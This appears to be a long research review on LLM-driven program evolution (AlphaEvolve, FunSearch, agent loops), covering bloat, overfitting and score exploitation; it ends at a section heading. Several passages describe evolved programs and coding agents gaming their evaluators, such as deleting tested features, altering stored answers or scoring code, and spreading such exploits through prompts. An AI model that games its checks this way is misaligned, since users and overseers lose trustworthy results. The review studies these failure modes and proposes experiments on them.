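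A formula takes in numbers and returns a number. It can't delete a file, sleep or crash an opponent, and the code that calculates its error runs separately, using answers that the formula can't alter. It can affect its score only through the numbers it returns. If the scoring code compares each of them with the right answer, a formula with zero error really is right at those points. It may still be wrong elsewhere, but that is overfitting. (So are the poles that protected division hides, since data points close to a pole would expose it.)

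The exceptions arise where the scoring code handles numbers carelessly. The formula 1/(x − x) got a perfect score earlier because the code skipped every point where the formula crashed. Programs can also exploit squared correlation, a common measure of fit. For the ten points that follow y = x² + x, the formula 500 − 3x(x + 1) has a squared correlation of exactly 1, although it falls as y rises and gives 170 instead of 110 at x = 10. This is harmless if the system also applies linear scaling, which turns the formula back into x(x + 1).

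The gap between the score and the user's goal is larger when the user wants the true law but the score measures only fit. Marc Schoenauer ran into this problem when evolving models of underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The models scored very well on a standard geological criterion, but an expert dismissed them as impossible because they were chaotic piles of rock. In symbolic regression, a formula can likewise match the data closely and still have the wrong form, as iMCTS's results on SymbolicArena showed. More data from the same range may not reveal the error.

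### A gap and a program that can reach it

These cases suggest that, in general, exploitation requires a behaviour that scores well without doing the task and a program that can produce it. Once the search finds such a program, selection favours it. The search may find one before it finds a real solution, since deleting a feature takes one edit and repairing it may take many.

Removing either condition is enough. According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg's users eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Changing the fitness function fixes only the gaps that somebody has noticed. For example, William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scoring each arrangement with the physicists' energy model. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected the model,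 the next result broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Restricting the programs can also block exploits that nobody has foreseen. A program without permission to write to the answer files can't delete them by any method. But the program must still be able to do its task. A simulated creature has to interact with the simulator's physics, including any errors in it. A patch for PHP has to change the PHP interpreter, although GenProg could have run the test script on an unpatched copy. The risk therefore grows with what the evolved programs can do. A formula can only return numbers, but systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes the candidates, evolve general-purpose code that can do whatever the computer running it allows.

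## What changes when a language model writes the variations?

LLM-driven program evolution keeps genetic programming's cycle of scoring and selection, but a large language model (LLM) writes the new programs.

### One step of the loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is the best-known example. According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a complete starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. The system then repeats these steps:

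1. Draw a parent from an archive of earlier programs, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them into a prompt with their scores and an instruction to improve the parent.
3. Have the LLM write its changes, each as a piece of existing code and the code that should replace it.
4. Apply the changes and run the evaluator on the new program.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the archive.

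An LLM can make changes that a random subtree swap could make only by luck. In one example, the evolving program trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version that was right on 79.6% of images and the current one, which is right on 86.2%. The LLM writes that the network is too simple, doubles its main blocks from three to six, and switches to a training method that discourages large weights.

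Selection happens when the system draws programs from the archive, and it favours high scores but also variety. AlphaEvolve's archive borrows from MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by chosen features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of these features. The archive also borrows from island models, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

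### From FunSearch to autonomous agents

Joel Lehman and colleagues had already used a code-writing model as a mutation operator for GP when DeepMind published FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch paired a pretrained LLM with an automatic evaluator and evolved short functions. Novikov and colleagues compare the two DeepMind systems:

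| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| LLM samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can be hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background material |
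| Scores | One | One or several |
| Larger LLMs | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting since 1969. AlphaEvolve is now a commercial product, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to supply code that already works and the measures they want to improve.

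Several open systems followed, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain that their system has no classical crossover because merging two programs would mean finding compatible regions in both and joining them without errors. Instead, the LLM edits one parent after reading several others, so it can borrow an idea without copying the code. *EvoX* (2026) evolves its search strategy as well as the programs, meaning how it chooses parents and whether it asks for a small refinement or a redesign.

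In 2026 some systems handed most of these decisions to the LLM. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, describe the change with two formulas:

standard loop: new program = Generate(Sample(archive))

agent loop: new program = Agent(archive, reference material, evaluator)

In the standard loop, the LLM only generates the variations. In the agent loop, a coding agent also chooses which old programs to read, edits and tests its code, and decides when a version is finished. Chen and colleagues had such an agent work for seven days on code for attention, a central computation in language models. It explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions. The resulting code was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own hand-tuned code.

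*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Anthropic's published task of speeding up a small low-level program. All the systems used the same LLM, Claude Opus 4.6.

| System | Evaluations | Evaluations that improved the best score | Final running time (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, standard loop | 363 | 12 (3%) | 2,740 |
| CORAL, one agent | 56 | 24 (43%) | 1,350 |
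| CORAL, four agents | 596 | 54 (9%) | 1,103 |

The improvement rates aren't quite comparable, because an agent can test its code privately before submitting it. The agents also did better on final running time, which doesn't have this problem.

Other systems have dropped the population. In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a single line of descent and give the LLM a summary of earlier attempts. They tested four frameworks with ten LLMs and measured how much each framework's results improved as the LLM got stronger. On route-planning problems, the frameworks with fewer hand-designed parts gained more. Four frameworks are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the move towards agents.

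*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records for packing circles into a square, but the starting program had beaten all ten old records before the LLM changed anything. The run used one LLM, kept one current best program, and cost $27.72 for 15 iterations. It raised the total score by only about 1%, nearly all of it in the first five iterations.

As of late 2026, no single design dominates. *GRAFT* (2026) still uses a genetic search over agent programs, in which an LLM combines parents using records of how they ran. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, November 2026) reports using teams of agents together with computer-checked proofs. The choice of algorithm may matter less than it seems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple and complex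 methods did about equally well on mathematical bounds when they searched the same space of programs.

### Differences from classical GP

| | Classical GP | LLM-driven evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Usually a small tree | A function, a file or parts of a codebase |
| Source of variation | Random swaps and replacements of branches | Edits that take account of what the code does |
| Prior | Random combinations of a fixed set of operators | Patterns learned from human code |
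| Candidates per run | Often hundreds of thousands or more | From about fifteen to thousands, though millions in FunSearch |
| Fitness | In symbolic regression, error on fixed data | Verifiers, benchmarks, running times or an LLM's judgement |
| Reach while running | In symbolic regression, only the numbers it returns | Whatever the computer running it allows |

Even with fewer candidate programs, an LLM-based system can test a very large number of solutions. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, instead of programs that build one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds. One call to the LLM can therefore lead to tests of millions of objects.

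The fitness function is also harder to write. In symbolic regression the data largely determine it, but an AlphaEvolve user may combine several measures and can have a separate LLM grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

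Systems differ in what they let an evolved program access. Assumpção and colleagues run each candidate in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time and memory. Sander's verifier shares no code with the evolved program and recomputes its result. In an agent loop, the agent that writes the program can also use tools. Chen and colleagues' agent can run shell commands and browse files, while Qu and colleagues let their agents call the evaluator but not see how it grades.

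### What the edits do

A sensible edit can still add little. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four open systems on mathematical and programming problems, with 100 iterations per run. They used an LLM to sort the edits into nine types, and its labels mostly matched human annotators' labels. The most common type was changing numerical settings. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

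Classical GP had trouble tuning constants by random mutation, and LLM-driven search seems to have a similar weakness. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numerical settings with a standard optimiser, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the run's final best score. A numerical optimiser could therefore have replaced much of the late search, using less computation.

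The LLM also often re-added deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of the lines it added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. Some of this may be useful, since restoring a line can undo a bad edit. But the share of re-added lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

### Mutation without selection

Selection could explain this repetition if only a few kinds of program score well. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, removed selection to see what the LLM does by itself. They gave it a program, asked for a mutated version, and accepted any valid result, regardless of how well it worked. They then asked it to mutate that version, and so on for 300 steps.

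The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language with conditions, loops, sensor tests and moves. Gurkan and colleagues counted the distinct programs and distinct skeletons in each chain. A skeleton keeps a program's structure but omits its details. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the same skeleton as "if there is a hazard to the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right".

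The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, giving 150 chains. In 71% of the chains, the LLM produced fewer than 100 distinct programs. In 87%, it produced fewer than 20 skeletons, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains repeated an earlier structure. Classical subtree mutation, applied to the same starting programs with a depth limit of four, produced about 270 programs and 143 skeletons per chain, so the language allowed many more structures than the LLM produced in most chains.

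The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The table shows averages over 30 chains for each of four wordings, and every chain started from the same program.

| Instruction to the LLM | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
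| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The counts were low partly because the chains often went in circles. In one, the LLM spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs. Asking for small changes doesn't fully explain the low counts, since 300 small changes could still add up to a large one.

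The choice of LLM mattered too. Of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all sharing one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. These differences are less certain, because each model ran only once with each of four instructions. The small grid language is also much rarer in training data than Python, and two programs with the same skeleton can behave differently. Still, the results show that an LLM can narrow the search even without selection. Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, which used ordinary programming languages and did have selection, suggest that repetition isn't limited to the grid language.

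### Prediction: slower bloat, from fewer causes

Crossover bias should disappear when a language model replaces the random swaps that cause it. This prediction would be wrong if LLM-driven systems also produced many tiny, unfit programs and removing them accounted for most of the growth in program size.

Long correct programs should still outnumber short ones, but an LLM's prior could weaken the effect. In the earlier example, about nine times as many seven-node trees as five-node trees correctly expressed x² + x. An LLM that has learned to write x * (x + 1) may be less than one-ninth as likely to write each longer version, which would cancel the advantage of their greater number.

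The LLM's own habits could either limit or encourage program growth. Most of Gurkan and colleagues' chains visited only a few skeletons. Since a skeleton keeps a program's structure, those chains also visited only a few sizes, so their programs can't have grown steadily. But Gurkan and colleagues asked the LLM only to change the program, and it may add code when an evolutionary system prompts it for a better one.

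Price's equation can separate the two sources of growth. Suppose the programs in an archive average 100 lines, the parents drawn from it average 104, and their children average 110. Selection has then added 4 lines to the average, and the LLM's edits have added 6. Repeating this calculation throughout a run would show whether growth comes from selection, as in classical GP, or from the way the LLM writes.

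Overall, programs should keep growing after their scores stop improving, though more slowly than under subtree crossover. Long runs in which size levels off along with the score would refute this prediction, provided nothing else limits length. An explicit length penalty would limit it, and a cap on the LLM's output or an archive that reserves places for short programs might too.

### Prediction: overfitting wherever few cases are reused

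An LLM-driven system tests fewer candidates, but this should protect it only slightly from overfitting. The counting bound for choosing among formulas also applies to programs written without knowledge of the scores. With 200 cases and d = 0.05, choosing the best of a million programs allows a gap of 0.21 between the average loss on those cases and the average loss on all possible cases. Choosing the best of a thousand reduces the gap only to 0.16. With 20 cases, the gap for a thousand programs rises to 0.50.

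The guarantee is weaker in practice because the prompt contains earlier scores, which influence the next program the LLM writes. But an LLM that tends to write ordinary-looking code may rarely produce the strange programs that fit only the test cases, so the real gap could be much smaller than the bound.

Some tasks should be safe from overfitting. If the goal is to pack 101 circles into a square and the evaluator measures exactly that, there are no other cases on which the packing could fail. The program that found it may be useless for 102 circles, but that doesn't matter if the packing is all we need. Overfitting should appear when the program itself has to work on new cases, as with a route-planning method or an agent.

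To test this, researchers could evolve programs with different numbers of selection cases and compare the selection scores with held-out scores. The gap should widen with fewer cases and more candidates. If it stayed near zero even with a handful of cases and thousands of candidates, the prediction would be wrong.

### Prediction: more exploitation as programs can reach more

Exploitation requires a flaw in the scoring and a program that can take advantage of it, which general code can do much more easily than a formula. A program that can write files might change the stored answers, and one that runs in the same process as the evaluator might change the scoring code. An agent with a shell could do either while writing the program, even if the finished program runs in a sandbox.

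Trying fewer candidates is also poor protection against exploits when an LLM writes the variations. Random mutation finds an exploit only by chance, but an LLM has seen a lot of test code and may recognise a weak check after reading it once. Its training may also make it less likely to cheat, an effect with no equivalent in classical GP.

An exploit with the top score can spread beyond its own descendants when the system includes it in prompts as an inspiration, because the LLM may copy the trick into unrelated programs. In a system that keeps only one program, the exploit replaces the current best in a single step. An archive with many cells preserves programs that don't use the exploit, although it may still appear in the prompts used to modify them.

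The cleanest test would keep the task, the LLM and the scoring rule the same and change only what the program and the agent can access. Exploitation should be more common when they can read or alter the evaluator than when it runs separately. If the rate didn't change with access, the prediction would be wrong, and the LLM's training or the scoring rule would more likely explain any exploits.

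## Do programs written by language models bloat as they evolve?

Programs written by language models can bloat as they evolve. In the clearest case, they became two to six times as long as equally good programs. In other experiments, they grew by about a third or not at all. Prompt wording seems to account for part of the difference.

### Longer code for the same score

Zhang and colleagues designed LLM-Meta-SR to improve the selection operator, the code that picks parents in genetic programming. In each of 20 generations, an LLM writes 20 new operators, 19 by combining pairs of earlier ones and one by altering the best. The system scores each operator by using it in short symbolic regression runs on four datasets and averaging the R² of the resulting formulas on held-out data.

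Without length control, the average operator kept getting longer while the best score levelled off. The theory of bloat predicts this pattern, which appeared here without any random swapping of branches.

Their bloat control has two parts. The first is a prompt instruction to keep the code within 30 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. Classical GP would discard any program over the limit, but an LLM can exceed a limit given in its prompt. The best operators from the complete system typically had 47 or 48 lines.

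The second part determines which operators survive. Old and new operators compete for 20 places, and each loses points to every rival that scores at least as well with the same number of lines or fewer. The more similar their code, the more points it loses. Suppose operator A scores 0.84 with 50 lines, B scores 0.84 with 80 lines, and C scores 0.83 with 70 lines. B and C both lose points to A. If B's code is 90% similar to A's and C's is 20% similar, B loses 0.9 points and C loses 0.2, so C ranks above B despite its lower score. The rule removes padded copies of good programs but keeps a longer program that works differently.

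Zhang and colleagues ran the system with and without bloat control, using two LLMs. They also varied whether the prompt included expert advice on what makes a good selection operator. The table shows the best operator's median length and score over three runs. All these versions leave out the system's method of pairing parents that do well on different datasets.

| LLM | Expert advice in prompt | Lines, with control | Lines, without | Score, with control | Score, without |
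|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 41 | 222 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Without bloat control, the operators were much longer and scored no higher. Lengths varied a lot between runs, and the figure of 222 lines comes from the only run of its kind that finished within 24 hours. But the operators were longer without bloat control in all four rows. The same was true when the LLM made five operators per generation by mutation instead of one. Those operators had 48 lines with bloat control and 101 without, and scored 0.82 in both cases.

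Switching off bloat control in this comparison also changed how operators survived, because each new generation then replaced all of the old one except its best member. Letting old operators compete with new ones can slow growth even if length plays no part in the competition. (Luke raised a similar objection to Soule and Foster's crossover experiment.) So the results don't show how much of the reduction came from the limit in the prompt, the penalty on length or the survival of older code.

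The expert advice shortened the code too, from 222 lines to 80 with one LLM and from 211 to 124 with the other. One item in the advice is to write clear, concise logic, which may be partly why.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that overlong code can hinder the search, but their final scores are almost identical with and without bloat control. The financial cost is more certain, because LLM providers charge by the amount of text.

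*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that model how people and LLMs play a repeated game. For each dataset, many programs fitted the players' behaviour almost equally well but varied in complexity. The researchers chose the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best, which deals with surplus length after the run instead of preventing it.

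### "Refine" and "refine and simplify"

Three studies of another system, LLaMEA, suggest that program growth depends on the instructions in the prompt. LLaMEA evolves complete optimisation algorithms, which search for the lowest value of an unknown function. In its simplest form, it holds one program at a time, has an LLM write a changed version, and keeps whichever scores better.

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025), the earliest of the three papers, tracked program size in tokens (the separate words and symbols in the code) during runs of LLaMEA with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Programs tended to get longer during a run, especially with GPT-4o.

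The relationship between complexity and score depended on the task. More complex programs tended to score higher on optimising unknown functions and packing items into bins. Simpler programs tended to score higher on the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), but complexity still rose with the number of evaluations. One version of LLaMEA found a near-optimal solution within the first 20 evaluations and never improved on it.

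These correlations don't prove that complexity helps or hurts. If later programs in a run are both longer and better, length and score will correlate even if the extra code does nothing.

*Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (van Stein, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a newer LLM, o4-mini, to compare six versions of LLaMEA, each in five runs of 100 programs. One version always asked the LLM to "refine and simplify" a program, and its programs stayed about the same length or got shorter. The best version used both that prompt and one asking for an entirely new algorithm, and kept only its best program. Its programs improved consistently without bloating, whereas those from other versions often grew more complex without a matching gain in performance.

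The request to simplify probably isn't the only reason for that success. Another version used the same two prompts but did worse. It had a population of four and could lose its best program between generations. The evidence on size is also rough, because van Stein and colleagues judged size from graphs and gave no numbers.

Code tends to grow when a prompt asks for refinement but not simplification. *LLaMEA-SAGE* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2026) used two prompts in runs with GPT-5 mini. The prompt "Refine the strategy of the selected solution to improve it" usually raised the code's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. The other prompt, which asked for a new algorithm different from earlier ones, almost always lowered it. The paper illustrates this with graphs of two runs.

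### A third longer, or no longer at all

Programs grew much less in EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs recorded by Pelleriti and colleagues. The runs cover four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and 16 tasks, six of them mathematical problems in Python and ten competitive programming problems in C++. The LLMs were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and two DeepSeek models.

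On the mathematical tasks, the median final program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program and had 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On the programming tasks, both ratios were about 1.0.

However, this measure misses the growth that matters most for bloat, which is growth after the score stops improving. It tracks the best program so far, which normally changes only when a new program scores higher. In the median run, the final best program appeared about three-quarters of the way through on the mathematical tasks and about halfway through on the programming tasks, so any growth in later programs would not show up in the figures.

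The ratios also make growth look smaller when the starting program is large. Adding 20 lines gives a ratio of 1.33 for a 60-line program but only 1.02 for a 1,000-line program. The programming tasks started from much larger programs, so their runs may have added as much code as the runs on mathematical tasks.

These were also short runs by the standards of genetic programming. On the mathematical tasks, a median of six edits separated the final program from the starting one. Growth of 33% over six edits is roughly 5% per edit. If that rate continued for 50 edits, the program would grow to about eleven times its original length, although nothing in the data shows that it would.

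Some systems limit growth through the design of their archive. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a system based on AlphaEvolve that evolves programs for shortening prompts. Each of its archives sorts programs into 48 cells by code complexity and by how much they shorten the text. A complex program can't replace a simple one in a different cell, so simple programs remain available as parents. If programs in a system like this don't bloat, the archive could be the reason, and the LLM may still tend to add code.

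### Deleted code that comes back

Besides growth, EvoTrace contains another kind of waste, the re-adding of deleted code, which made up about 30% of added lines in the median run. These lines typically returned after five iterations. In one run on a geometry problem, the LLM changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old value was back by the fifth iteration, gone again by the ninth and back again by the fourteenth.

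Pelleriti and colleagues describe the 30% in their main text as identical lines, but according to their appendix the figure also includes lines that return with different numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing.

The share of repeated lines rose in nearly every run, by a median of 0.3 percentage points per iteration. Some increase is to be expected because deleted lines accumulate, so a new line has more of them to match.

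This cycling is a different fault from bloat, which makes programs slower and harder to read. If one edit deletes a line and a later edit restores it, the program ends up the same length, but the LLM calls and evaluations are wasted. Cycling was also common on the programming tasks, where the best programs hardly changed in length.

Bloat in classical GP depends on selection, but Gurkan and colleagues found that LLMs return to earlier programs even without selection.

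Bloat and cycling may still have a common trigger. When few edits improve the score, the search drifts in whatever direction its operators favour. Random operators can drift towards long programs because long programs are so numerous, while an LLM may drift back to code it has already written. But cycling also occurs early in a run, so a lack of improvements can't fully explain it. Pelleriti and colleagues also found no consistent change in cycling after each new best program across 26 runs.

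How an LLM submits its edits strongly affects one form of cycling, in which old lines return with new numbers. On one programming task, such lines made up 20% of changed code when DeepSeek's reasoning model sent only its changes, but 2% when it rewrote the whole program. The share was 44% with Gemini 3 Flash and 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Four possible causes of growth

Programs will grow if longer ones score better and so become parents more often. Some evidence supports this. The *LLaMEA-SAGE* system of van Stein and colleagues learns which code features go with high scores, then prompts the LLM to increase or decrease the most influential one. On one set of test functions, it almost always prompted the LLM to increase some measure of complexity. In EvoTrace, edits that added a component beside existing code were 1.21 times as common in the ancestry of final programs as among all edits.

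This can't explain all of the growth, because complexity also rose on the travelling salesperson problem, where simpler programs tended to score higher. If that was also true among the programs competing to be parents, selection should have shortened the code, so the LLM's edits must have lengthened it by more than selection shortened it.

Growth from selection for size may also be useful. With its advice to increase complexity, *LLaMEA-SAGE* reached good scores sooner than plain LLaMEA, but the two finished about level, and five runs of each were too few to show a statistically significant difference.

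Results with GPT-5 mini suggest that bloat does not come from a general tendency to write long programs. The model's new algorithms were usually less complex than the evolved programs they followed, but it tended to add complexity when revising. In LLM-Meta-SR, merging code is unlikely to be the main cause of bloat. Most prompts asked the LLM to combine the strengths of two operators, which might encourage it to keep code from both, but operators also bloated when more of them came from mutation.

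The two *LLaMEA-SAGE* prompts are the best evidence that wording matters, because the LLM and the task were the same for both. But the prompts differ in more than whether they request improvement. A request to refine a program encourages the LLM to build on the existing code, while a request for something new allows it to start again.

**Long parents in the prompt.** An LLM that sees a long parent program may write another long one, but a long parent is not enough to cause growth. In *LLaMEA-SAGE*, both prompts included a parent program, yet complexity usually fell when the prompt asked for a new algorithm. Long parents may explain why added code persists, since an LLM that revises a program usually keeps most of it.

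The best explanation for the bloat is that LLMs add more code than they remove when asked to improve existing code. Selection for larger programs probably contributes on tasks where more complex programs score higher.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

A set of controlled runs could test these explanations. Each would use the same LLM, task and starting program, and change one thing.

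| Change | If growth stops, the likely cause is |
|---|---|
| Choose parents and example programs at random, but keep the wording of the prompt | Selection for size |
| Ask for a different version instead of a better one | The request for improvement |
| Show a shorter parent that behaves in the same way | Long parents in the prompt |

If programs kept growing under all three changes at once, the most likely cause would be the LLM's own tendency to add code. In the first test, the system should still evaluate each program and show its score, so that only the choice of programs differs.

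None of these studies ran the full comparison. Gurkan and colleagues came closest by removing selection, but they asked the LLM to change programs, not to improve them, and they measured the variety of programs instead of their length. *Code Evolution Graphs* includes runs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote each program without being given a parent program. Those runs remove both selection and the parent, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

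Researchers could partly answer this question without new runs by using EvoTrace, which records the full code of more than 10,000 programs and the parent of nearly every one. From these records, they could calculate the two terms of Price's equation, which separate growth due to selection from growth due to the LLM's edits. Pelleriti and colleagues list the effects of selection rules and prompts among their open questions.

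A different experiment would measure how much of the added code affects the score. Researchers could delete one block at a time, rerun the evaluator, and count the blocks whose removal leaves the score unchanged. If the amount of effective code stayed constant while the program grew, as in Langdon's multiplexer trees, the added code would be inert. If effective code grew as well, the LLM would be adding code that works but achieves little.

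Such a test needs care. Two blocks may do the same job, so deleting either one changes nothing but deleting both breaks the program. Many evolved optimisers use random numbers, so their scores vary from run to run. A block that handles rare inputs will look useless if the evaluator never supplies them.

Pelleriti and colleagues built software that can remove parts of a recorded program and score the rest, but they don't report what share of the code was effective. In one of their examples, a geometry problem, the LLM removed the program's entire final phase and adjusted several settings, and the score rose by 0.067. This suggests that deletion can help, though the new settings may explain part of the gain.

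### Do newer models bloat less?

Newer models show no sign so far of producing less bloat. GPT-4o was the newest of the three models in *Code Evolution Graphs*, and its programs grew most clearly. In LLM-Meta-SR without bloat control, GPT-5 Mini wrote longer operators than GPT-4.1 Mini when the prompt included expert advice (124 lines against 80) and slightly shorter ones when it didn't (211 against 222). The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues also revised the prompts for GPT-5 Mini.

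Without the expert advice, GPT-5 Mini's operators also took much longer to run than GPT-4.1 Mini's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a more capable model explores more elaborate designs when nothing restrains it.

Among the studies that tracked program size during a run, EvoTrace includes the newest models, but Pelleriti and colleagues don't break down program length by model. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. When asked for at most 30 lines, GPT-5 Mini typically produced a best operator of 47 lines, about the same as the 48 from its predecessor, GPT-4.1 Mini. A stronger model might follow the limit more closely.

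## Do programs evolved with language models overfit their scores?

Programs evolved with language models do overfit, most clearly when their scores come from a few cases or vary from run to run. Some other failures look like overfitting but have a different cause, since the program works well on new problems of the kind it evolved on and badly on other kinds.

### The best of many scores is too high

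Luck affects any score from a limited test, and it usually inflates the highest of many scores. Suppose 100 programs are all 60% accurate, and each one's score is that true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, the highest score will be about 67.5%, which is 2.5 standard deviations too high, but the same program would average 60% on a fresh test.

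The excess grows slowly, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 candidates to 3.2 for 1,000. Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If their true quality varies as much as the errors do, the best of 100 scores is still about 1.8 standard deviations too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, a term that *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies to LLM-based systems.

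A lucky score does extra harm in an evolutionary run, because the program that got it can stay in the archive and become a parent. If its score is 7 points too high, a later program that is really 5 points better will usually still score lower.

A program's score depends partly on luck, because the program or the scoring may use random numbers and because the test includes only some of the possible cases. Running the program again on the same cases averages out the randomness in the runs, but new cases are needed to average out the luck in which cases were chosen.

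The LLM also sees earlier scores, so later programs aren't independent of the test cases. Giving it less feedback limits the overfitting. Suppose the only feedback is whether each new program beat the best so far. For any given sequence of the LLM's random choices, 100 rounds can then lead to at most 2¹⁰⁰ final programs, however long those programs are. For that many programs, the counting bound on the gap is 0.06 with 10,000 selection cases and 0.43 with 200. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines compression as a possible explanation for what keeps this gap small when LLM agents do machine-learning research.

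### Choosing an agent by its exam results

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* shows the winner's curse in the design of scaffolds, which are programs that answer a question through a series of LLM calls. Two evolutionary systems, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve, searched for scaffolds that solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A third method, which used no evolution, sampled 50 scaffolds independently from an LLM and kept the one with the best score. Each score came from three attempts at the 30 questions of the 2024 competition, and the 2025 questions served as the test.

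All three methods' scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy between the two years. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but simple hand-written scaffolds lost only about 5%. These scaffolds ask the LLM the same question five or ten times and take the most common answer, and they beat all three automatically designed scaffolds on the 2025 questions.

Luck alone would produce an extra drop of about this size. According to the study, reducing the standard deviation of a majority-vote scaffold's accuracy to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts at each question, so with three attempts the standard deviation is at least 2.2 points. If other scaffolds are about as noisy, the best of 50 equally good ones will score about 5 points above its true accuracy.

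When the researchers scored the chosen scaffolds again with ten attempts per question, accuracy on the 2024 questions fell too, and ShinkaEvolve's apparent difference from independent sampling disappeared. In a comparison of single runs, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

Overfitting also occurs with independent sampling, which has no parents, generations or mutation, so choosing a winner by a noisy score is enough to cause it. Replacing GP's trees and random cuts with an LLM therefore can't remove this kind of overfitting.

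The same study compared simple sampling with evolution on tasks where noise matters less. With a budget of $20 per problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. A second baseline, which shows the LLM a few earlier working programs without regard to their scores, did so on six. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. At these budgets, selecting parents by score seems to add little, although the score still determines the final choice.

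### Public scores and private tests

The study judged the contest programs by their public test scores and treated extra scoring as unnecessary because those scores hardly vary between runs. But a stable score can still misrepresent how a program will perform on new cases. Pelleriti and colleagues used the same ten problems in EvoTrace, their collection of recorded runs, and rescored the best programs on the private tests that decided the original contests.

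The table counts the private results they list for each system. A rise or fall is the change in rating points from the starting program to the final one.

| System | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 0 | 7 | 3 | 45 |
| GEPA | 1 | 6 | 1 | 489 |
| OpenEvolve | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1,995 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1,610 |

Two of the four systems, EvoX and OpenEvolve, overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on. (The paper's summary counts slightly fewer results than its detailed list.) That percentage doesn't show how much the severity varied. Three of the ten drops in score were of one to three points, which hardly matter, while three were of hundreds or thousands of points.

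On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although ShinkaEvolve's public score had risen. On another, three of the four systems lost points. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the choice of problem predicts overfitting better than the choice of system. The table has only one result for most pairs of system and problem, so it can't show which system overfits least.

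### How much of the search is tuning?

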